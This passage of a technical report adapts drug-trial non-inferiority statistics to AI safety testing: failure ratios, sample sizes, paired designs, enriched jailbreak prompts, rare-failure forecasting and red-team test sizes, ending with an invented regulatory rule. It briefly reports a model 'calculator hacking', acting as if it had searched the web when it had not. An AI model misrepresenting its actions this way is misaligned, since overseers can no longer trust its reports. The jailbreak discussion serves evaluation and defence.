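The stopped Novartis trial shows that a ratio near 1 can be weak evidence that two groups face similar risk. Three patients in each group had a serious event, which gave a ratio of 1.02 and an interval from 0.14 to 7.62. The simple formula would have given an upper limit of about 5.

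### AI-supported breast screening with a margin of 1.2

MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, applied a much stricter ratio to an AI system. The reference was the normal process, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the candidate process, AI software sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk image, and two read each high-risk image.

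The main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) was *interval cancer*, a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The paper set a margin of 20%, or a ratio of 1.2.

The AI group had 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women (1.55 per 1,000), and the control group had 93 among 52,872 (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI passed because the upper bound, 1.18, was below 1.2.

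By the simple formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have changed the trial's result. With about 175 cancers in total, the trial could pass only if AI-supported screening appeared somewhat safer than the standard process. If the two were equally safe, a trial with this many cancers would pass less than a quarter of the time.

The result is weaker evidence of an improvement. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news release from *The Lancet*, reports that AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The measured rate was 12% lower, but the interval includes 1, and with a p-value of 0.41, chance could easily explain the difference. The release also reports 27% fewer cancers of aggressive types, based on 43 cases against 59. The simple formula gives an interval of about 0.49 to 1.08 for that ratio,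 which is also compatible with no effect. Gommers and colleagues present the figures for cancer types as descriptive only.

The trial's results are compatible with an increase of up to 18% in interval cancers, or about one more for every 3,200 women screened. But screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference less likely to be due to chance. An earlier analysis also found that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. These benefits make a good case for adopting the system with continued monitoring, even though the trial did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

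## How many failures a test must observe

A developer can calculate before testing how many failures a ratio test needs to observe, which depends mainly on the margin. A developer who skips this step may pay for a test that even a good candidate would probably not pass.

### The planning rule

Suppose the candidate and the reference answer equal numbers of prompts and are equally safe, so the true ratio is 1. If the test finds D failures in total, each configuration has about D/2, and the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

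√(2/D + 2/D) = 2/√D

The candidate passes if the measured log ratio plus 1.96 standard errors is below ln M. In 10% of tests, chance pushes the measured log ratio more than 1.28 standard errors above its true value of zero. For a 90% chance of passing, ln M therefore has to equal 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives:

D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln M)²

The numerator is about 42 for every margin. The number of prompts for each configuration is D divided by twice the failure rate.

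| Margin | Total failures needed | Prompts each if 1% fail | Prompts each if 0.1% fail | Prompts each if one in a million fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 611 | 30,600 | 306,000 | 306 million |
| 1.5 | 256 | 12,800 | 128,000 | 128 million |
| 1.8 | 122 | 6,100 | 61,000 | 61 million |
| 2 | 88 | 4,400 | 44,000 | 44 million |
| 3 | 35 | 1,750 | 17,500 | 17.5 million |

The first and third rows match the event counts that *Assessing the Cardiovascular Risk of Anti-Diabetic Therapies* (Zink, Chakravarty and colleagues) lists for the FDA's two limits for diabetes drugs.

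The rule assumes that the true ratio is 1, and the number of failures needed changes greatly if it isn't. If the candidate fails 1.2 times as often as the reference, which a margin of 1.5 allows, the test must observe about 850 failures to give the candidate a 90% chance of passing. If the true ratio is 0.8, about 108 are enough. A developer who expects a small loss of safety should plan for the larger number.

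A test also needs to observe fewer failures if its power is lower or its allowed false-pass rate is higher. COSTOP, a Ugandan trial, tested whether adults with HIV could safely stop taking a preventive antibiotic. According to *Safety of discontinuing cotrimoxazole prophylaxis among HIV infected adults on anti-retroviral therapy*, the trial planned for 494 events at a margin of 1.25, with 80% power and a false-pass rate of 5%. With 90% power and a false-pass rate of 2.5%, the same margin would require about 845 events.

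The 4 in the formula comes from splitting the test equally. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the general version, which replaces the 4 with 1 ÷ (p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of patients in one group. If a developer runs only a tenth of the prompts on the candidate, a margin of 1.5 requires about 710 failures instead of 256.

### Which tests are practical

Automated tests can handle 12,800 or even 128,000 prompts per configuration. Two chatbots that each fail 1% of the time would together produce about 1,300 failures in 130,000 responses, roughly as many as the 1,302 heart events that the liraglutide trial recorded in 9,340 patients. A test with 128 million prompts per configuration is much harder, because comparing two configurations would cost $256,000 even at a tenth of a cent per response, and few developers could write that many realistic, distinct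 prompts.

Human judging is practical only for the smallest of these tests. At one minute per response, one person needs about 11 weeks to read 25,600 responses and more than two years to read 256,000.

A model can read the responses first, so that people check only the ones it flags. If the model misses 16% of failures, the developer has to run about 152,000 prompts per configuration instead of 128,000. If it also flags 2% of safe responses, people have to read about 6,400 responses, which is less than three weeks' work. Statistically correcting the model's labels is less promising for rare failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that this method's advantage over purely human judging is greatest when about half of the responses fail.

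Tests of AI agents produce fewer runs but often more failures per run. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 41 simulated office tasks, three times each, and a person read every run that the grading code flagged. Claude Opus 5.5 committed a violation in 26 of 120 answered runs and GPT-6 Astra in 27 of 123. With Astra as the reference, the ratio is 0.99, but even if every run were independent, the interval would extend from about 0.61 to 1.59, so Opus 5.5 would not pass at a margin of 1.5.

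At these failure rates, a ratio test would need about 450 independent runs of each model. When failures are this common, the test needs to observe somewhat fewer than 256 of them. The developer would have to write hundreds of distinct tasks and find people to read the flagged runs. These are bigger obstacles than the cost of computing, since the existing runs of the two models cost only $182.

### Giving both configurations the same prompts

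A *paired* design gives every prompt to both configurations and compares the two responses. Most drug trials cannot do this with patients, but medical researchers can do it with stored material. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* tested AI on 275,900 past mammograms, with a non-inferiority margin set as a ratio. Only 2,792 of the cases were positive.

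Suppose the chatbot and its compressed version answered the same 20,000 prompts and 15 of their failures were on the same ones:

| | Reference fails | Reference is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate fails** | 15 | 11 |
| **Candidate is safe** | 5 | 19,969 |

*McNemar's test* (1947) uses only the 16 prompts on which the configurations disagree. If the configurations were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and 11 or more of the 16 would go against the candidate 10.5% of the time. The observed decline in safety is therefore not statistically significant.

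*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate. Kübler and colleagues gave several versions of Llama 3.1 8B about 25,000 benchmark questions. One version, which stored part of the model's working memory in a compact 8-bit format, scored 0.79 percentage points below the original. About 2,280 answers changed between right and wrong, roughly 1,240 of them from right to wrong. The p-value was 0.00002, strong evidence of a real decline. They calculate that, with typical figures for such models, pairing cuts the variance of the measured difference to about a fifth.

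They also found that answers change for harmless reasons. Rerunning the original model changed the scores on 1.3% of questions, and moving it to different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. Harm should therefore be judged by whether more answers change for the worse than for the better, rather than by how many change.

McNemar's test can't replace a non-inferiority test, because it checks whether there is any decline, not whether the decline is smaller than the margin. The 8-bit version raised the share of wrong answers from 57.6% to 58.4%, and the upper end of the interval for the ratio of the two is only about 1.02. The 8-bit version would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.1, although McNemar's test flags it. The opposite mistake, treating "no significant difference" as a pass, is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports on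 equivalence, 59 of which made that mistake.

Nor is the ratio of disagreements the risk ratio. In the chatbot example, the disagreements split 11 to 5, a ratio of 2.2, but the risk ratio is still 26 ÷ 20 = 1.3, because the 15 shared failures count for both configurations. A paired non-inferiority test has to include them. The standard error of the log ratio becomes:

√((11 + 5) ÷ (26 × 20)) = 0.175

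Pairing narrows the 95% interval from 0.73–2.33 to 0.92–1.83, but the candidate still does not pass at 1.5.

For planning, let s be the fraction of each configuration's failures that occur on prompts where the other also fails. A small pilot can estimate s. Pairing multiplies the required number of failures by 1 − s. If half the failures are shared, a margin of 1.5 requires 128 failures instead of 256, and the number of prompts also halves. If failures are mostly random, so that a prompt that fails once is unlikely to fail again, s is close to zero and pairing saves little.

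The exact method and the interval can disagree near a threshold. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied McNemar's test to safety labels from about 1,600 pairs of responses. For one comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, the interval for the increase in failures lay just above zero, but the exact p-value was 0.0535, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The regulator should therefore name one method in advance.

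Testers can also run the reference twice on every prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used this to check the whole procedure. The two sets of reference responses should differ only by chance, so a systematic difference reveals a fault. Using the average of the two as the baseline also reduces noise in the comparison.

### Repeated answers and similar prompts

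It is tempting to reach 128,000 responses by asking 1,280 prompts 100 times each. But answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so the hundredth adds much less information than the first. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the formula for the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would estimate the failure rate equally well. For n answers with a correlation of c between any two:

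effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

The correlation can be substantial when failures are rare, because a few prompts may cause most of them. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a large majority of prompts produced no failures in several models. Suppose one prompt in 100 causes a failure 10% of the time and the others never do. The overall failure rate is 0.1% and c is about 0.1. A hundred answers to one prompt then give as much information as about nine independent answers, and the 128,000 responses give as much as about 11,800. Answers to a single prompt can never give more information than about ten independent answers, however many times the tester repeats it.

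Pairing recovers some of this loss. If both configurations fail on the same few prompts, the luck of choosing those prompts affects both failure rates and largely cancels in the ratio. It does not cancel if compression creates weak points that the reference lacks.

Paraphrases, translations and prompts built from the same template cause a similar problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tested ten prompts at least 240 times each. Its pooled comparison correctly treats each prompt as one observation, which gives ten observations rather than 2,460.

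A practical remedy is to calculate the interval by *resampling* whole groups. The computer repeatedly draws prompts at random, with replacement, and includes every answer from both configurations for each prompt drawn. The spread of the resulting ratios gives the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this method on 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, resampling the questions rather than the 180 versions. With a separate set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest changes it could reliably detect were 11 to 23 percentage points.

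Repeating prompts is still useful for finding out which ones are dangerous. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts. New prompts are usually a better use of the budget for comparing failure rates. However, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that errors from the choice of judge or prompt wording do not shrink as a test grows.

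### Stopping early

A developer rarely knows the exact failure rate in advance, so a fixed number of prompts may produce too few failures. The developer can instead keep adding prompts until the two configurations together reach 256 failures. Using only the combined total to decide when to stop does not bias the result, since the total does not show which configuration is doing worse.

But if a developer checks the ratio after each fifth of the test and stops at the first pass, the false-pass rate rises from 2.5% to about 7%. *Group sequential* designs prevent this by setting a stricter standard for early checks. A common version is the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. With one check halfway and another at the end, it requires 2.80 standard errors at the first check and 1.98 at the second, instead of the 1.96 required for a single check at the end.

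At a margin of 1.5, the candidate passes halfway if it accounts for at most 61 of the first 128 failures. Otherwise, it passes at the end if it accounts for at most 138 of all 256, the same limit as without the early check. An equally safe candidate would pass halfway about one time in three, and one that fails half as often almost always would. The developer can also abandon a test that is going badly without raising the false-pass rate.

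Other methods allow a check after every response. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts one that works like a series of bets. A simplified version for a margin of 1.5 starts with a score of 1. Each reference failure multiplies the score by 1.25, and each candidate failure multiplies it by 0.833. The candidate passes when the score reaches 40.

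A candidate at the margin produces 60% of the failures, so the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1. The score therefore does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 40 is at most one in 40, or 2.5%, no matter how often the developer checks it. A candidate as safe as the configuration it is compared with would pass after fewer than 200 failures on average, though about one in five such candidates would need more than 256. The calculation assumes that failures are independent.

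Richter and colleagues' own test raises an alarm when a model's behaviour has changed by more than a set tolerance, and it detected altered models with a few hundred prompts. It is suitable for monitoring a released system, but the absence of an alarm is not a pass. The Bayesian stopping rule in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends a test when the estimate is precise enough, which does not by itself limit the false-pass rate.

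### Testing many hazards at once

A chatbot may have to pass a separate test for each of 12 hazards, such as those on AILuminate's list. If each test has 90% power and the results are independent, a candidate exactly as safe as the reference passes all of them only 0.9¹² = 28% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires about 99% power on each test. At a margin of 1.5, that means observing about 458 failures per hazard, or 5,500 in total.

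Requiring a candidate to pass the test for every hazard does not increase the risk of approving a bad one. A candidate that is unacceptable on one hazard has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that hazard's test, so corrections for multiple comparisons, such as the Holm method in the software library *evalci* (2026), are unnecessary here. They matter when a regulator searches many results for signs of harm, because 12 independent tests, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time.

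A single test that pools all the hazards needs only 256 failures, but it can hide a serious decline. If the candidate fails three times as often on one hazard and equally often on the other 11, and all 12 are equally common, the pooled ratio is only 1.17. The candidate would pass about half the time with 256 failures and almost always in a much larger test.

Two systems with the same overall violation rate can differ widely by task. In Sadon and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both committed violations in 22% of their runs. On refunds and order support, Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18 runs and Astra in none. On confidential fields and planted documents, Opus 5.5 did so in 3 of 36 runs and Astra in 12 of 36.

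Kübler and colleagues supplement their pooled test with one based on the largest decline on any single benchmark. For one compressed Llama model, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the second test gave 0.014. Like McNemar's test, the second test can detect a decline but cannot show that a candidate is within a margin.

A regulator can instead test a few *priority hazards* separately and pool the rest, or use *tiered margins*, which are stricter for more severe hazards. The table assumes three severe hazards and nine milder ones.

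| Rule | Failures needed for a 90% chance that an equal candidate passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 12 at 1.5 | 256 | Can hide a large decline on one hazard |
| Test three at 1.5 and pool the other nine at 1.5 | About 1,480 | Can hide a large decline on a milder hazard |
| Test three at 1.5 and nine at 3 | About 1,940 | Allows several milder hazards to more than double |
| Test all 12 at 1.5 | About 5,500 | Needs the most prompts |

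Tiered margins are the best compromise if the regulator adds a pooled limit of 1.5 across all 12 hazards. That limit would catch a broad decline in safety across the milder hazards, and it needs no extra prompts because it is calculated from the same failures.

The regulator can also fix the order of the tests. *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial* reports that the empagliflozin trial did this for its four main comparisons. If the severe hazards come first, a developer whose candidate does not pass one of them can stop before paying for the rest. But the severe hazards may also cause the fewest failures. Testing a hazard that causes one failure in 100,000 responses takes 100 times as many prompts as testing one that causes one in 1,000, unless the tester uses harder prompts.

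## Testing for failures too rare to count

Developers usually test a system that seldom fails by giving it harder prompts. If two configurations each fail once in a million ordinary conversations, a test with a margin of 1.5 needs about 128 million conversations for each. If the developer can find prompts on which they fail 10% of the time, fewer than 1,300 prompts each are enough. The FDA relied on the same idea when it had diabetes-drug companies enrol patients at high risk of heart disease. But the regulator wants to limit the ratio of failure rates in ordinary use, which may differ from the ratio on hard prompts.

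### When a ratio carries over

An *enriched test* uses prompts that provoke failures more often than ordinary use does. Let H be a configuration's failure rate on the hard prompts and U its failure rate in ordinary use. The *carry-over assumption* is:

U of the candidate ÷ U of the reference = H of the candidate ÷ H of the reference

The hard prompts can exaggerate failures a thousandfold, as long as they exaggerate them equally for both configurations. In this invented case they do not:

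| | Reference fails | Candidate fails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 10.00% | 10.02% | 1.002 |
| Ordinary conversations | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3 |

The hard prompts are jailbreaks, which defeat both configurations equally often. Compression has also given the candidate a new fault that garbles a number, such as a drug dose, in about one of every 5,000 responses. This raises its failure rate from 10% to 10.02% on the hard prompts and from 0.01% to 0.03% in ordinary use. With 5,000 hard prompts per configuration, the expected counts are 500 failures for the reference and 501 for the candidate, and the upper end of the interval for the ratio is about 1.13. The candidate easily passes at a margin of 1.5, but over ten million conversations it would cause 3,000 failures, compared with 1,000 for the reference.

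A regulator can tighten the margin to allow for the ratio being higher in use than on hard prompts. If past releases suggest that the ratio in use is at most 1.25 times the ratio on hard prompts, a limit of 1.5 in use becomes a margin of 1.2 on the test. The test then needs about 1,260 failures instead of 256, which is still practical when failures are common. In the invented case, the multiplier would have to be 3 instead of 1.25, so the candidate would need to fail less than half as often as the reference on hard prompts.

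The Jailbreak Benchmark shows how an attack can narrow the gap between failure rates for different types of content. On plain prompts, the eight systems failed 13 times as often on sexual content (20.31%) as on violent crime (1.56%). Under attack, the rates were 17.67% and 16.67%, a ratio of 1.06. The 13-fold figure is imprecise because there were only three failures on plain prompts about violent crime, but the lower end of its interval is still about 4. The judge's false alarms may also have caused some of the narrowing.

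These figures compare two hazards on the same systems, so they do not measure how much an attack would distort a comparison between a candidate configuration and its reference. Maple and colleagues suggest that the hazards systems refuse most often have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass, and this explanation could also apply to configurations. If two configurations differ mainly in how reliably they refuse, an attack that gets around refusals in both will hide most of the difference.

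### Evidence from successive GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares hard-prompt results with failure rates in real use, based on ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The hard prompts came from real conversations in which models had previously misbehaved. The researchers also tried *deployment simulation*, in which they cut off recent conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply.

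The table shows five of the changes they measured. Each ratio is the newer model's failure rate divided by the older one's.

| Type of failure and models | Ratio on hard prompts | Ratio on replayed conversations | Ratio in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 1.36 | 1.66 | 3.33 |
| Harassment, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 2.28 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
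| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 2.71 | 1.76 | 2.19 |

In the first two rows, the failure rates on the hard prompts rose by a factor of less than 1.5, while the real rates more than doubled. In the third, the hard prompts showed a change in the wrong direction. A real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The hard prompts showed the right direction in 7 of these and the replayed conversations in 12. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, because no model failed on any of the extremism prompts.

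Some of the real rates are probably based on a few dozen failures, and the conversations changed between releases, so the individual ratios are rough. They are still strong evidence against assuming carry-over without checking. The choice of prompts may partly explain the poor carry-over. Prompts on which older models failed cover those models' weak points but may miss new ones. Selecting hard prompts by the reference's failures therefore gives the candidate an advantage.

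Replaying conversations worked better for ratios than for some absolute rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Running the reference configuration in the same simulation cancels such an error only if the simulation distorts both configurations' rates by the same factor.

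### Weighting prompts by real use

A tester can keep the hard prompts and correct for their being over-represented. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the standard formula, which multiplies each failure by a weight:

weight = the prompt's share of real use ÷ its share of the test

For example, risky prompts might make up 0.1% of real conversations but half of a 10,000-prompt test. Each risky prompt then has a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary one a weight of 1.998. If the reference fails on 500 of the 5,000 risky prompts and none of the ordinary ones, its estimated failure rate in real use is 500 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or 0.01%.

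One failure on an ordinary prompt would count as much as 999 failures on risky ones and would raise the estimate to 0.03%. A formula for the *effective number of failures* shows how little information remains when a few prompts carry most of the weight:

(sum of the failures' weights)² ÷ (sum of their squared weights)

For 500 risky failures and one ordinary failure, the result is about 2.2, so the estimate from these 501 failures is about as uncertain as one based on two failures.

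The estimate is more misleading when the ordinary prompts produce no failures. By the rule of three, 5,000 ordinary prompts without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.06% on such prompts, six times the overall estimate. The estimate still appears precise, because it rests on 500 failures of equal weight. Making ordinary prompts a larger share of the test reduces the uncertainty but loses some of the efficiency gained from enrichment.

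Weighting also can't correct for prompts that the test lacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from real users. By two measures, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Real attacks might be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them to check against. Attackers also switch to new prompts when they find ones that work, so a fixed set of weights won't stay accurate for long.

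Replayed conversations don't have to be weighted because they already occur in their real proportions, so they also contain few rare failures. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million replayed ones. OpenAI rates traditional tests as better for rare but severe risks.

### Forecasting from near misses

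A prompt that produces a safe answer today might produce a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain:

1. They measure each test prompt's probability, p, of producing the harmful output, either by sampling many answers or by reading the model's own probabilities for a specific answer.
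2. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the riskiest one in 100,000.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest failure probability by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 prompts fails with probability 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved. Halving it again gives a forecast of 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and once more gives 10⁻¹, or one failure in ten attempts, for the riskiest of 100,000.

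When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were within that range, and the average error was about fiftyfold. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a failure is likely to appear, but they are far too coarse for a margin of 1.5. The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, so the results do not show how well the method works when users behave differently from the test.

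Later methods estimate individual probabilities from fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

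They also found that the number of attempts can change which model looks safer. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their most predictable answer, each complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74.0% of them and Qwen with 63.9%. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

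Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate a model's failure rates before and after safety fine-tuning from one batch of samples. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the model's next words. ALE reverses that change and continues past the original model until failures are common. From 1,024 samples at one such point, it calculates the failure rate and how quickly the rate's logarithm is changing, then extends a straight line back to estimate the rates for both models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. The tests covered only one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

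Both methods require access to a model's internal workings or its word probabilities, which a regulator may not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare events from outside a model, though its experiments are about answers that use excessive computing resources. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, which avoids building an unsafe version of it. They repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

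### Whether forecast errors cancel in a ratio

On a logarithmic scale, the error in a forecast ratio is the candidate's error minus the reference's. An error that affects both equally disappears, while unrelated errors add up. If each forecast has a typical log error of σ and the two errors have a correlation of c, the ratio's typical log error is:

σ × √(2 × (1 − c))

If two forecasts are each typically off by a factor of three, their ratio is typically off by a factor of 4.7 when the errors are unrelated and 1.6 when their correlation is 0.9. A candidate with a forecast ratio of 1 would pass at a margin of 1.5 only if the correlation exceeded 0.98.

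ALE's results include both outcomes. In four coding tasks, it overestimated the failure rates of both an earlier and a later version of a model, so the errors partly cancelled in the ratio between them, which was off by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6 in three tasks and 3.8 in the other. In a fifth task, ALE's estimate was 1.5 times the direct count for the earlier version but only 0.12 times the count for one later version. A ratio of those two estimates would make the later version look 12 times safer, relative to the earlier one, than the counts do.

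Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show that the method of Jones and colleagues normally overestimates the worst risk, but can underestimate it when a rare group of prompts causes many failures and the test happens to contain none of them. Two similar configurations tested on the same number of prompts should share most of the overestimation. But if compression creates such a group of prompts only for the candidate, the reference's forecast is too high and the candidate's is too low. Both errors then favour the candidate, and they occur with the kind of new weakness that the regulator wants to find.

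In their closest test of comparison by forecast, Jones and colleagues predicted which of two attack-writing models would find the more effective attack for a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. Forecasts can therefore reveal large differences between configurations and suggest where to test further, but they should not be used to decide whether a candidate meets a margin of 1.5.

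### Counting failures in a limited release

A developer can also release the candidate to a small share of users and count failures in real conversations. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and a failure rate of 0.01%, and it sends 5% of conversations to a candidate that is equally safe. Because the split is uneven, the developer has to observe about 1,350 failures, compared with 256 for an even split. This takes about two weeks if the developer detects every failure. If failures occur once in a million conversations, it takes almost four years.

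The developer should run both configurations over the same period and assign users to them at random. In OpenAI's data, failure rates for a typical category varied more during one model's release than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted system prompts during the release. A developer who compares the month before a change with the month after could mistake such drift for an effect of the change.

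If the developer counts failures from user complaints, the counts also depend on which failures users notice and report. Unequal reporting distorts the ratio just as a judge does when it misses more of one configuration's failures. Suppose the reference fails 100 times and the candidate 200 times, but users report 20% of the reference's failures and 10% of the candidate's. The developer then receives 20 complaints about each. Users might report fewer of the candidate's failures because its mistakes sound more convincing. Publicity about a new version or a more prominent complaint button could lead them to report more. Complaints are a particularly poor measure of misuse, since someone who wanted dangerous instructions will not complain about receiving them.

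A better method is to draw random conversations from both groups and judge them blind, as in a test before release. Williams and colleagues used a fixed set of AI graders to judge about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies. They calculated that a new type of misbehaviour occurring in more than about one in 35,000 replies would very probably appear at least ten times in the sample. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so it could not reveal failures specific to those uses.

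Near misses can provide an earlier warning. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring the failure probabilities of real prompts during a release and forecasting how long the release can continue at low risk. Even with such monitoring, a limited release is suitable only for failures that society can tolerate. It is not a reasonable way to calculate a ratio for failures that could each cause a catastrophe, because enough of them would have to happen first.

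### How large a clean red-team test must be

To test for the most serious failures, developers often use *red-teaming*, in which people or automated tools try to make a system misbehave. Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a red team must try before finding no failures is meaningful evidence that failures are rare.

| True failure rate | Prompts needed to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% | Prompts needed for tenfold evidence that the rate is only half as high |
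|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The last column gives the number of prompts at which a clean result is ten times as likely from a system that fails half as often as the stated rate as from one that fails at that rate. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough to reach that ratio for a failure rate of 1%. A system that fails on 0.1% of prompts would still have a 59% chance of a clean result on it. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

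Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a procedure for testing in stages that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the dangerous ability is absent.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per attempt, but testers have to count the attempts correctly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. In Kaur's illustration, such a campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign would then multiply the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the campaign would instead break acceptable systems 85% of the time, five failed campaigns would together provide slightly less evidence than that one. To estimate the 90% figure, the red team has to try its methods on a positive control.

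Meeting one of these floors supports an absolute limit on failures, not a ratio limit, and only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a test with no failures places no upper bound on failures in real use. If the failure rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure can't double the odds that a system is the safer of the two kinds. Kaur argues that in that case developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

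## A complete threshold, worked through

The chatbot in the earlier examples fails about once in 1,000 conversations, which is often enough for a developer to count its failures on ordinary prompts. A regulator could therefore write a complete ratio rule for the chatbot's compressed version. The rule below and the test results that follow it are invented.

### The model rule

1. The rule covers routine changes that add no new abilities, such as compression.
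2. Before testing, the developer registers the exact candidate: its model file, numerical format, system prompt, filters, tools and settings. An independent laboratory keeps working copies of the current version and of the original approved version, which is the frozen reference.
3. A failure is a response that could cause serious injury if someone followed it. An AI judge screens every response. Two people who don't know which configuration wrote a response then check each one that the judge flags.
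4. After registration, the laboratory draws 130,000 prompts at random from the past three months of conversations. Each configuration answers each prompt once. If the candidate gives no answer, that counts as a failure.
5. The candidate passes if it meets four conditions:
   - The upper end of the 95% interval for its risk ratio to the current version is below 1.5.
   - The upper end of the 95% interval for its own failure rate, corrected for failures that the judge misses, is below 0.2%.
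   - The test detects a positive control built to fail twice as often as the current version. The interval for the control's ratio must lie above 1 and include 2.
   - The upper end of the 95% interval for the candidate's risk ratio to the frozen reference is also below 1.5.
6. If the candidate does not pass, the current version stays in service. The developer may test again on fresh prompts, but each new test allows half the false-pass rate of the one before.
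7. Approval covers only the registered configuration, and only up to ten million conversations a year.

For the first update, the current version is also the original, so the first and last conditions are the same.

### Reasons for the clauses

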